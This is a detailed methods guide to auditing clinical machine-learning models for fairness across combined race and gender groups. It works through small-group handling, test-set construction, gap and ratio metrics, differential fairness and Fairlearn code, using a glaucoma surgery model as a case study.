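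*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that standard BISG estimates of a disparity are biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for surname, address and other known facts. An auditor looking for racial disparities can hardly assume that. BISG is also weakest for the smallest groups. Wastvedt and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest racial and ethnic groups, 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Commonly used census surname tables do not separate Asian people from Pacific Islanders.

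A safer use of BISG is to check recorded race and ethnicity. If it estimates that a clinic has hundreds of Hispanic patients but the clinic's records show none, the registration form is probably the cause.

### How fast groups multiply

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a European audit with three two-valued attributes, a gender field with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

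2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

That leaves out age. Even a data set of 100,000 patients would have an average of only 39 per group, and if 5% of patients had the outcome, each group would have an average of about two patients with it.

Groups in real data also vary widely in size. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, split 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups by gender, age and race or ethnicity. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. A quarter of the groups had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

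### What to do with small groups

The simplest rule is to drop every group below a minimum size. Souligne and Subbian's FairLogue (2026), a Python toolkit for intersectional audits of clinical models, has an optional filter for this, which they set to 20 patients in their test of a glaucoma model. However, this rule can remove the group for which the model performs worst. If three large groups have TPRs of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 and a group of 15 patients has a TPR of 0.40, dropping the small group cuts the equal opportunity difference from 0.42 to 0.04.

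Merging small groups into "Other" keeps every patient in the audit but averages people who may have little in common. Suppose a model flags 4 of 10 sick Native American women and 9 of 10 sick Asian men. Their combined TPR is 0.65, although the separate rates are 0.4 and 0.9. Another problem is that, in the Michigan results, most children recorded as "Other" had parents who described them differently.

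A third option is to limit how many attributes the audit crosses. The *meval* toolbox (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), designed mainly for medical imaging, lets the user set both this limit and a minimum group size. With a limit of two, the audit would check Black women and women over 80, but not Black women over 80 as a separate group.

The last option is to keep every group and report the uncertainty. This hides the least, but Herlihy and colleagues warn that estimates from so few patients are often uninformative and may be unreliable. A careless reader may also trust a TPR of 0.33 that comes from only three patients. Privacy rules can prevent full reporting. All of Us, the large US health study that supplied the glaucoma data, requires researchers to mask small subgroups in publications.

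A reasonable compromise is to list every group with its counts, as far as privacy rules allow, but calculate the main gap only from groups above the minimum. Auditors should name the groups they left out and say that they reached no conclusion about them. If one of these groups matters clinically, they should gather more data on it from earlier years or other hospitals. They should merge groups only for a clinical reason, as when joining neighboring age bands, and never because the groups' results are similar.

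### Counting patients with the outcome

A minimum of 20 patients per group does little to ensure a reliable TPR, because the TPR is calculated only from patients who had the outcome. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model that predicts bleeding in people who take certain antidepressants. The citalopram group included 43 Asian patients, enough to meet the minimum. But only 5% of all citalopram patients bled, so we would expect about two cases among the 43, or about one woman and one man if the sexes were equally represented. A TPR calculated from two cases can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is undefined if there are no cases.

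The minimum should therefore apply to the denominator of each rate, which for a TPR is the number of patients with the outcome. At a base rate of 5%, a group needs about 400 patients to have 20 with the outcome. Many groups will qualify for a comparison of selection rates or FPRs but not of TPRs, and the audit should report which comparisons each group qualifies for. Even 20 patients with the outcome is a low minimum, since one more missed case lowers the TPR by 0.05.

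### Building the test set

The audit needs patients whose data the developers did not use to train or tune the model. A flexible model can partly memorize its training patients, which makes its error rates on them lower than they will be in the clinic. The data must be split by patient rather than by visit or image, because one person may have several. In a chest X-ray study, Sutariya and Petersen made sure that no patient appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. In their skin cancer study, they split the data by lesion rather than by patient, which left some risk of patient overlap that they considered unimportant.

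The test set should also keep each group's natural base rate. Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in two groups, with base rates of 5% and 10%. The selection rates are 0.135 and 0.17, so the demographic parity difference is 0.035. Rebalancing the test set so that half of each group is sick would raise both selection rates to 0.45 and eliminate the difference. In the first group, the share of flags that are correct would also appear to rise from 30% to 89%.

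TPRs and FPRs are less vulnerable because each is calculated from only sick or only healthy patients. This can justify including more sick patients from small groups, as long as they are different people chosen at random. Sutariya and Petersen aimed for 35 positive images for each diagnosis in each of five racial groups. Auditors can use such a test set to compare error rates, but its raw selection rates don't reflect those in the clinic. An auditor who knows what fraction of each group was sampled can correct them by weighting.

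Developers often oversample a rare outcome by duplicating the rows of sick patients so that the model learns more from them. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. With four copies of each sick patient and a random 80/20 split, a copy in the test set has a 99% chance of having another copy in the training set. The model has then been trained on nearly every sick patient in the test set but none of the healthy ones, so its TPR is likely to be too high. The glaucoma study may have this problem. A 20% test set from its 3,880 patients would contain 776, but the published counts by gender add up to 835, which suggests that the oversampling came before the split.

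Duplicates in the test set also add no information. Suppose the model flags three of five sick Black men. If each man appears four times, the model flags 12 of 20. The TPR is still 0.60 and the group now meets a minimum of 20, but the evidence still comes from five men. Standard formulas would treat them as 20 and make the uncertainty look half as large as it is. Developers should split the data by patient first, then oversample only the training set.

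### What to fix in writing before looking at results

Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing how the model performed, because with hundreds of possible groups some will look bad by chance. An auditor with the opposite motive could raise the minimum size until an awkward group disappears. To prevent both, the auditor should write down the following before computing any group's results:

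- the outcome, the decision threshold and the main fairness measure
- the source of each protected attribute, including who entered it and whether "gender" means sex assigned at birth or gender identity
- the categories and age bands, and where multiracial patients go
- what happens to patients with missing attributes and, if race is inferred, the range of errors to try
- which attributes to cross, and how many at once
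- the minimum numbers of patients with and without the outcome
- which groups to merge if they fall below the minimum, and how to list those left out
- the hospitals and dates that supply the test patients, and how to check that none of them were in the training data
- any deliberate oversampling, with the weights that undo it

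## Computing error rates and gaps for each combined group

Once an auditor has formed the groups and prepared the test data, one table is enough to compute all three measures. Each row is a patient, with a predicted risk, a recorded outcome and a value for each protected attribute. The procedure has five steps:

1. Flag every patient whose predicted risk is above the clinic's threshold.
2. Join the patient's attributes into one group label, such as "Black woman".
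3. Count the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in each group.
4. Divide those counts to get each group's selection rate, TPR and FPR.
5. For each rate, subtract the lowest group's value from the highest.

Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, define the gaps this way for all the groups that result from crossing attributes such as race and gender. With g standing for any one of those groups:

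demographic parity difference = max selection rate(g) − min selection rate(g)

equal opportunity difference = max TPR(g) − min TPR(g)

FPR gap = max FPR(g) − min FPR(g)

The equalized odds difference is again the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. With only two groups, these formulas give the same results as the single-attribute versions. When there are more groups, the two gaps can involve entirely different patients, so an audit should name the groups with the highest and lowest rates for each gap.

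In pseudocode, including the minimum denominators that the auditor fixed beforehand:

```
for each patient:
    flag  = (risk > threshold)
    group = race + " " + gender

for each group:
    count TP, FP, FN, TN
    selection_rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
    TPR = TP / (TP + FN)   if TP + FN >= minimum, else "not assessed"
    FPR = FP / (FP + TN)   if FP + TN >= minimum, else "not assessed"

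for each rate:
    gap = highest assessed value - lowest assessed value
    print gap, the two groups, and their denominators

equalized_odds_difference = larger of TPR gap and FPR gap
```

Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, a documentation page for a free Python library, has an example small enough to check by hand. It contains 18 made-up records with two attributes, one taking the values a, b and c and the other 6 and 8. Counting the outcomes in each combination gives this table:

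| Group | TP | FN | FP | TN | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| a, 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | undefined |
| b, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| c, 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c, 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With no minimum, the demographic parity difference is 0.67 and the equal opportunity difference is 1.00, the largest possible value. Grouping by letter alone gives TPRs of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, a gap of 0.20, and grouping by number alone gives no gap. The increase to 1.00 comes entirely from groups with one positive case each. For this reason, Fairlearn strongly advises printing the group counts beside the rates.

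Group "b, 6" has no negative cases, so its FPR is undefined. Software can mishandle undefined rates. Fairlearn shows a missing value for a combination with no members. But if a group has members and no positive cases, scikit-learn's recall function, which the Fairlearn example uses to compute TPRs, returns 0 by default and prints a warning. An auditor who overlooked the warning would record a TPR of 0 for that group, and this false zero would determine the size of the gap.

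### The glaucoma study

Souligne and Subbian tested FairLogue on a model that predicts whether a patient will have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. It is a logistic regression with 56 predictors, such as vital signs and other illnesses, and it uses health records from All of Us. The cohort had 3,880 patients, of whom 726 (18.7%) had the surgery. The model's AUC was 0.709. These are the results for a held-out test set, which the paper describes as 20% of the data:

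| Group | Patients | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 300 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| White | 485 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Women | 433 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Men | 402 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Black women | 170 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Black men | 130 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| White women | 238 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| White men | 247 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest gives the gaps:

| Measure | Race only | Gender only | Race and gender |
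|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| FPR gap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The equal opportunity difference for the combined groups is twice that for gender alone and four times that for race alone. Souligne and Subbian interpret this as a sign of compounding inequities that single-axis audits can miss, but the disparities were consistent with chance in their own counterfactual analysis.

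White men have the lowest TPR (0.45), meaning the model failed to predict more than half of their surgeries, and White women have the highest (0.78). This does not fit a pattern of compounded disadvantage. The gap of 0.33 would be the same if the rates for Black women and Black men took any values between 0.45 and 0.78. A large max-min gap shows that at least two groups differ, but not that a minority is worse off or that two disadvantages have added up.

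The single-axis rows don't show that the TPR gap between women and men differs by race. Women's TPR is 0.33 higher than men's among White patients but 0.06 lower among Black patients. Black women's TPR is 0.66, lower than the rate for women overall (0.72) or Black patients overall (0.69), though a reader who knew only those two rates would probably expect it to be near 0.70 or above. This difference of a few points is the closest thing in the table to a penalty specific to Black women, and it is much smaller than the headline gap. Black men have the highest FPR, at 0.43, so if a flag led to extra appointments, they would have the most needless ones.

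Other models do show the pattern that "compounded disadvantage" suggests. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a model on US law school data to predict who would pass the bar exam, and its TPR was 0.96 for White men and 0.77 for Black women. The equal opportunity difference between these two groups is 0.19, which is smaller than the one in the glaucoma study.

### Why combining attributes never shrinks the gap

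The intersectional gaps in the glaucoma study had to be at least as large as the single-axis ones, because every single-axis rate is a weighted average of intersectional rates. To prove this, let n(r, g) be the number of sick patients of race r and gender g, and let TP(r, g) be the number of them whom the model flags. The TPR for race r is the total flagged divided by the total sick:

TPR(r) = [TP(r, women) + TP(r, men)] / [n(r, women) + n(r, men)]

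Each TP(r, g) equals n(r, g) × TPR(r, g). Substituting this and writing w for the share of the race's sick patients who are women gives:

TPR(r) = w × TPR(r, women) + (1 − w) × TPR(r, men)

Since w is between 0 and 1, TPR(r) lies between the two intersectional rates. The same is true for each gender, so neither single-axis gap can exceed the intersectional gap. The proof also works for FPRs, using shares of healthy patients as weights, and for selection rates, using shares of all patients. It extends to the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, because neither gap can shrink when single-axis groups are replaced by intersectional ones. The argument still holds with a third attribute, such as age, but has more terms.

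The race gap equals the intersectional gap only if women and men of the race with the highest rate share the highest rate of any combined group, and women and men of the race with the lowest rate share the lowest. That almost never happens in real data, so nearly every audit will find a larger gap after combining attributes, even when the model has no real disparity. A larger gap is therefore not evidence of disparity by itself. An audit provides useful evidence when it reports which groups differ, by how much, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

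A model that is fair across races and across genders may still be unfair across combined groups, as Molina and Loiseau note in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. At worst, a model could have a TPR of 0.50 for each race and each gender but a TPR gap of 1.00 between combined groups.

The weights can even reverse the direction of a single-axis gap. In this invented example, the model does better for women than for men of the same race:

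| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 of 80 (0.50) | 8 of 20 (0.40) |
| White | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 64 of 80 (0.80) |
| Both races | 58 of 100 (0.58) | 72 of 100 (0.72) |

Overall, though, women's TPR is 0.14 lower, because most of the sick women are Black and the model performs worse for Black patients. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* illustrates it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely to get in overall, although only four of 85 departments showed bias against women and six against men. An auditor who saw only the bottom row might try to raise detection for all women, when the problem is detection in Black patients of both genders.

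### How a size filter breaks the rule

The proof requires both audits to use the same patients. A minimum group size can violate this requirement, because a racial group may meet the minimum as a whole but fall below it once it is split by gender.

Suppose an audit requires at least 20 sick patients per group. The model flags 80 of 100 sick White women, 80 of 100 sick White men, 6 of 15 sick Native American women and 9 of 15 sick Native American men. By race, the Native American group has 30 sick patients and a TPR of 0.50, compared with 0.80 for the White group, so the gap is 0.30. By race and gender, both Native American groups fall below the minimum, so the audit compares only White women with White men and reports a gap of zero. Without the minimum, the intersectional gap would be 0.40.

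An intersectional gap that is smaller than a single-axis gap is therefore a reliable sign that the two calculations used different patients or that one of them is wrong. A larger intersectional gap does not rule out either problem. In the glaucoma study, the race rows and the combined rows each contain 785 patients, but the gender rows contain 835. The study's minimum of 20 patients per group may explain why the other 50 are missing from the race and combined rows. If every group had the same base rate, the gender gap among the 785 would be about 0.19 instead of 0.17. The discrepancy is small, but an auditor can avoid it by computing the single-axis gaps twice, once for all patients and once for those who remain in the combined groups.

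### Checking published rates

Readers can check an audit's arithmetic even when it reports only rates, because the selection rate depends on the base rate. If women and men have the same base rate π, the formula for the selection rate gives:

selection rate gap = π × (TPR gap) + (1 − π) × (FPR gap)

Here each gap is the women's rate minus the men's. In the glaucoma study women have a TPR that is 0.1661 higher and an FPR that is 0.0133 lower, and the published demographic parity difference is 0.0692:

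0.0692 = 0.1661π − 0.0133(1 − π), which gives π = 0.0825 / 0.1794 = 0.46

That would mean 46% of the patients in the test set had surgery, compared with 18.7% in the cohort. The next table compares the other published figures with the values each base rate would produce if every group had that rate.

| | Base rate 18.7% | Base rate 46% | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference, gender | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
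| Demographic parity difference, race | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.104 |
| Demographic parity difference, race and gender | 0.140 | 0.184 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy | 0.661 | 0.655 | 0.651 |

The first row matches at 46% by construction, so only the other rows are evidence. The combined gap for race and gender is much closer to the published value at 46%. Accuracy also fits better, but this is weak evidence because the model is about equally accurate for patients with and without surgery. The race gap fits neither column. If Black and White patients had surgery equally often, the race gap would lie between the TPR gap of 0.080 and the FPR gap of 0.103, but the published value is just above both. Black patients in the test set must therefore have had surgery slightly more often than White patients, which would also bring the combined gap closer to 0.200.

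The estimate of 46% relies on women and men having similar base rates, which we can partly check with the weighted-average formula. The TPR for White patients is 0.61. A weighted average of 0.78 for White women and 0.45 for White men equals 0.61 only if women were about 48% of the White patients who had surgery. Women were 49% of all White patients in the table, so White women and White men had surgery at nearly the same rate. For Black patients, the rounded TPRs are too close together to show whether women and men had similar rates.

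A plain 20% sample of the cohort would contain about 145 patients who had surgery, but the 835 in the table include about 384 (46%). Oversampling would explain the high share of surgeries, but these numbers don't show whether it came before the split. Duplicating surgery patients until they made up half of the data would produce a test set of about 1,262, whether done before the split or separately within the test set, so some other step must also have changed the sample. The published code and pipeline scripts should show the order of the steps.

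The high base rate affects the demographic parity differences most. If the model kept the same TPRs and FPRs in a clinic where 18.7% of every group needed surgery, the difference would fall from 0.20 to 0.14 for the combined groups and from 0.07 to 0.02 by gender.

The team's later paper, *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), shows why audits should report group counts with gaps. *FairSelect* tested models that predict strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and reports an equalized odds difference of exactly 1.000 for a decision tree across groups defined by race and gender. A TPR gap of that size would mean that the tree caught every stroke in one group and none in another. The test set had 2,383 patients and a stroke rate of 14.8%, or about 353 strokes, so each of the four groups should have had dozens of strokes unless the rates varied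 enormously. Group counts would show whether the result came from an extraordinary failure, a very small group or an error. The paper also gives two conflicting baseline values for the equalized odds difference of a support vector machine. The baseline results list 0.174, but a later table reports a fall of 0.362 to 0.138, which implies a baseline of 0.500.

### Software

In *FairSelect*, Souligne and colleagues write that support for intersectional evaluation "varies widely across implementations". This is more accurate than the gap Souligne and Subbian present FairLogue as filling, which is that most fairness tools emphasize comparisons along one attribute. The R function *eval_eq_opp* compares false negative rates, with confidence intervals, between two groups only. But Fairlearn has handled combined attributes for years, and Wang and colleagues used it in a tutorial on simulated psychiatric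 data, motivated by the overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black men. OECD's *Intersectional Fairness*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes open-source software from Fujitsu built specifically for combined attributes.

In Fairlearn, passing two columns instead of one is enough:

```
from fairlearn.metrics import (MetricFrame, count, selection_rate,
                               true_positive_rate, false_positive_rate)

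frame = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"n": count, "selection rate": selection_rate,
             "TPR": true_positive_rate, "FPR": false_positive_rate},
    y_true=outcome, y_pred=flag,
    sensitive_features=patients[["race", "gender"]])

frame.by_group                               # one row per combination
frame.difference(method="between_groups")    # highest minus lowest
```

The count here covers all patients in a group, so the auditor still has to count those with and without the outcome separately. A tool that accepts one attribute with many values can also handle combined groups if the auditor first joins race and gender into a single column.

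FairLogue and Fairlearn calculate the three basic measures in nearly the same way, and FairLogue's main addition is its counterfactual analysis. FairLogue also reports the race-only, gender-only and combined results together and keeps the TPR and FPR gaps separate. Fairlearn's equalized odds function returns only the larger of the two gaps, so the code above is more informative. Fairlearn added a dedicated function for the equal opportunity difference in version 0.11.0.

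The function of the same name in AIF360, another Python library, instead subtracts the TPR of one "privileged" group, which the user chooses, from the TPR of the unprivileged group. If an auditor made White men the privileged group in the glaucoma study and pooled everyone else, the result would be about +0.28, assuming equal base rates. The plus sign shows that the model detects a larger share of the other patients' surgeries than of White men's, which a max-min gap cannot show. However, pooling hides the difference between Black women (0.66) and White women (0.78). Two audits that both report an "equal opportunity difference" may therefore not be comparable, so an audit report should give the formula as well as the name of the software.

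Fairlearn can also compute the gap for one attribute separately within each group of another. If the auditor enters gender as a "control feature" and race as the sensitive feature, Fairlearn outputs one race gap for women and another for men. In the glaucoma data, the TPR gap between Black and White patients would be 0.12 among women, with White women higher, and 0.27 among men, with Black men higher. These gaps are in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in the race-only gap of 0.08.

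## Ratios, size weights and other ways to summarise many groups

The max-min gap depends on only two groups, however many the audit covers. It is also the same size, 0.02, whether the two rates are 0.01 and 0.03 or 0.90 and 0.92. Researchers have proposed several alternatives. In the formulas below, "all" means every sick patient and "rest" means the sick patients outside group g.

| Summary | Formula for TPRs | Question it answers |
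|---|---|---|
| Max-min gap | max TPR(g) − min TPR(g) | Per 100 sick patients, how many more does the model catch in the best-served group than in the worst-served? |
| Worst-case ratio | min TPR(g) / max TPR(g) | How does a sick patient's chance of a flag in the worst-served group compare with the chance in the best-served? |
| Group against everyone else | TPR(g) − TPR(rest) | Does the model work worse for this group than for other patients? |
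| Group against the overall rate | TPR(g) − TPR(all) | How wrong is the model's headline TPR for this group? |
| Size-weighted gap | the previous row, without its sign, × the group's share of patients | How many patients does the disparity affect? |

Ratios are useful when errors are rare. If a model wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients in one group and 3% in another, the FPR gap is only 0.02, but the second group gets three times as many false alarms per healthy patient. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used worst-case ratios of TPRs and FPRs to check models that predict who will drop out of treatment for opioid addiction.

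A ratio changes, however, when the auditor counts the patients the model missed instead of those it identified. In the glaucoma study, the model correctly predicted 78% of surgeries among White women and 45% among White men, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. It missed 22% among the women and 55% among the men, so the men's miss rate was 2.5 times the women's. The difference is 33 percentage points either way. An auditor who reports ratios should therefore calculate them from the error that does the harm and state which error that is.

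Ratios also become unstable when a small group has few patients with the outcome. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, warn of this for their own model, which predicts hospital readmission among diabetes patients. The ratio of the lowest TPR for any racial group to the highest was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.69), even though the test set contained 2,254 readmissions.

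### Choosing a reference group

Comparing a group with the overall rate always gives a smaller gap than comparing it with everyone else, because the group is part of the overall rate:

gap from overall = (1 − group's share of sick patients) × gap from everyone else

The difference matters most for large groups. If a group contains 80% of the sick patients and its TPR is 0.30 below everyone else's, it is only 0.06 below the overall TPR. In the glaucoma study, if every group had surgery equally often, the overall TPR was 0.64 and the comparisons are:

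| Group | TPR | Against overall | Against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.66 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Black men | 0.72 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| White women | 0.78 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| White men | 0.45 | −0.19 | −0.28 |

Both columns give a result for each group, so an auditor can see that the model works worst for White men and that Black women are close to average. The max-min gap of 0.33 does not show which group has the worst result.

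### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues turned the worst-case ratio into a standard called differential fairness, which Islam and colleagues, from the same research group, later set out in full. A model meets the standard at level ε if, for every pair of groups g and h and every possible output y:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | g) / P(Ŷ = y | h) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, all groups have identical rates. The smallest ε that satisfies the condition for flags is the natural logarithm of the highest selection rate divided by the lowest. Morina and colleagues extended the definition by putting TPRs or FPRs in place of selection rates. Their version of equalized odds requires both ratios to stay within the limits, so its ε is the larger of the two. For the glaucoma model, the published rates give:

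| ε | Race only | Gender only | Race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| FPR | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Equalized odds | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 0.55 is ln(0.78/0.45). Undoing the logarithm gives e^0.55 = 1.73, so the model was 1.73 times as likely to flag a White woman who needed surgery as a White man who did.

Islam and colleagues relate ε to the "80% rule" in US employment law, which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. That limit corresponds to an ε of 0.22. The glaucoma TPRs would pass the rule by race but fail it by gender and for the combined groups. However, the rule concerns favorable decisions such as hiring, and a clinic can't use it to decide how much missed disease to tolerate.

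As with max-min gaps, if ε for the combined groups is within a limit, so is ε for race alone, gender alone or any other subset of the attributes, because pooling groups only averages their rates. An auditor then doesn't need to check each attribute separately. In Islam and colleagues' university admissions example, which involves Simpson's paradox, ε is 1.51 for race and gender together, 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender.

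The definition comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much anyone can learn about a person from a published result. Here ε limits how much anyone can learn about a patient's race and gender from a flag. Among glaucoma patients who need surgery, learning that the model flagged someone raises the odds that the patient is a White woman rather than a White man by a factor of 1.73. Islam and colleagues also prove that ε limits how unequally a model can distribute any benefit between groups, but they assume that the model's output is the final decision. In most clinics, doctors can see the patient and override the flag, so ε measures disparity in the flags rather than in the care.

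A rate of zero makes ε infinite. To avoid this, Islam and colleagues add a small number α to the count of each output in each group. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 sick patients in one group and none of five in another. With α = 1, the second group's TPR becomes 1/7 and ε is 1.7. With α = 0.1, it becomes 0.1/5.2 and ε is 3.7. The arbitrary choice of α therefore determines most of the result. A rate just above zero can also make ε very large. Morina and colleagues tested an income model across groups defined by gender, age and race, and estimated an ε of about 8.1 for FPRs. The highest FPR was therefore more than 3,000 times the lowest, so the lowest must have been almost zero. Few readers would learn much from that ε without seeing the underlying rates.

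### Weighting each gap by group size

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use "fairness gerrymandering" to mean disparities that single-axis audits hide. They aim to protect all the groups that a simple rule can pick out from people's protected attributes. There are far more of these groups than an auditor could list, and possibly infinitely many. Kearns and colleagues don't try to protect every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong.

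Their standard for demographic parity requires, for every group g:

share of patients in g × |selection rate(g) − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

The weight for FPRs is the share of all patients who are in the group and healthy, and the weight for TPRs is the share who are in the group and sick. If 46% of each group in the glaucoma test set had surgery, the weighted TPR gap is 0.028 for White men and 0.002 for Black women. Multiplying 0.028 by the 785 patients gives 22, so the model would have to correctly predict 22 more surgeries among White men to raise their TPR to the overall TPR.

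Kearns and colleagues include the weight so that they can estimate the gaps for all groups from one data set. In a data set of 10,000 patients with a selection rate of 0.30, the typical sampling error (the standard error) of that rate in a group of 20 is about 0.10, but multiplying by the group's share of 0.002 shrinks it to 0.0002. In a group of 5,000, the error is 0.006 before weighting and 0.003 after. Kearns and colleagues prove that, because the weight offsets the noise in small groups, the remaining error depends on the total number of patients and the complexity of the model and the grouping rules. Differential fairness has no such weight, so it needs a reasonable number of patients in every combined group.

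An auditor can search for the worst group without listing every group by training a second model to predict the first model's flags from protected attributes alone. If the second model succeeds, its rule describes a group that the first model flags unusually often or rarely. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a learning problem that no known fast method solves in every case. Ordinary methods such as regression still often work on real data.

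### Objections to the size weight

Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weight lowers the standard for small groups. If one group is ten times smaller than another, its gap can be ten times larger and still pass. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of patients has no protection, because even the largest possible gap, 1.00, gives a weighted gap below the limit. Disadvantaged groups are often small in the data, so the measure may allow failures that affect the patients an intersectional audit is meant to protect.

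Their second objection is that the weight gives developers a reason to collect less data. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of patients overall, a gap of 0.70. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the developers recruit more of these patients until they make up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. (Himmelreich and colleagues mistakenly print this as 0.014, which understates the increase.) With a limit of 0.05, the model would pass before the recruitment and fail after it, though it had not become any worse. The example keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but even if it fell as the group grew, the weighted gap would still be about 0.11.

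Weighting by the group's share of the clinic's patients, instead of its share of the data, would remove much of this incentive but would not answer the first objection. Islam and colleagues also criticize the weight, though they concede that a utilitarian could defend it because reducing a gap in a large group helps more people.

The weighted measure also doesn't guarantee that a model that passes for every combined group will pass for each single attribute. Suppose Black women and Black men are each 10% of patients, and each group's selection rate is 0.10 below the overall rate. The weighted gap is 0.01 for each group but 0.02 for Black patients together. If the limit were between 0.01 and 0.02, the model would pass for both combined groups and fail for race.

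Size weights are useful for searching among thousands of groups and for estimating how many patients a fix would help, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model fair. An audit of race and gender has few enough groups that it can report each unweighted gap with its uncertainty.

### Inferring combined groups from single attributes

An auditor may have reliable TPRs for each race and each gender but too few patients in some combinations. Molina and Loiseau worked out what the single-axis rates reveal about the combined groups. For TPRs, their exact result needs two conditions. Race and gender must be unrelated among sick patients, and also unrelated among the sick patients whom the model flags. Bayes' rule then gives:

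TPR(race, gender) = TPR(race) × TPR(gender) / TPR(all)

Because the rates multiply, the values of ε add. For the glaucoma model, this predicts an ε of 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.37 for the combined groups, well below the actual 0.55. The individual predictions are worse:

| Group | Predicted TPR | Actual TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Black men | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| White women | 0.69 | 0.78 |
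| White men | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The formula predicts the highest TPR for Black women, whose actual TPR is the second lowest. It assumes that women have the same relative advantage over men in each race, but in these data only White women have an advantage.

Even when the attributes are unrelated in the population, a model can have equal rates on each attribute and unequal rates across the combined groups. Molina and Loiseau give an example with two unrelated attributes in which the model flags three-quarters of the people in each of two combined groups and one-quarter in each of the other two. Every single-axis rate is one-half, so ε is zero for each attribute, but ε for the combined groups is ln 3, or about 1.10.

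When the conditions fail, Molina and Loiseau offer a bound that covers most comparisons. If we repeatedly pick two people with the same prediction and compare their groups, then in all but a share δ of cases:

ε ≤ sum of single-attribute ε values + 2√2 × d / √δ

Here d measures how far the data depart from the two conditions and is zero when both hold. With δ = 0.10, the multiplier on d is 8.9, so even a d of 0.1 multiplies the limit on the ratio between groups by 2.4. Himmelreich and colleagues reject this kind of standard because the excluded 10% of comparisons may include the small group with the worst results.

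Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that their bounds are loose. The simple sum did better in their tests on US census data with eight protected attributes, where it was reasonably close to the true value on average. They improve it by combining attributes where there is enough data. An auditor with four attributes could compute ε directly for race with gender and for age with disability, then add the two. Adding values this way may be the only practical option when there are many attributes, but computing ε directly is safer for race and gender alone.

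### One name, several formulas

Different audits use the same abbreviation for different calculations. The last column applies each formula to the glaucoma rates by race.

| Name | Used by | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOD, "equal opportunity difference" | Souligne and Subbian | TPR gap | 0.08 |
| EOD, "equalized odds difference" | Wang and colleagues (opioid treatment) | larger of TPR gap and FPR gap | 0.10 |
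| EOR, "equal opportunity ratio" | Wang and colleagues (opioid treatment) | lowest TPR / highest TPR | 0.88 |
| EOR, "equalized odds ratio" | Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An | lowest TPR / highest TPR | 0.88 |
| "Equalized odds ratio" | Fairlearn | smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio | 0.75 |
| "Average odds difference" | AIF360, with White patients as the privileged group | average of the signed TPR and FPR gaps | +0.09 |

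Adding the TPR and FPR gaps would give another value, 0.18. Averaging signed gaps is the most dangerous of these choices. If a model's TPR is 0.10 lower for Black patients and its FPR is 0.10 higher, it misses more disease and raises more false alarms in that group, yet the average gap is zero.

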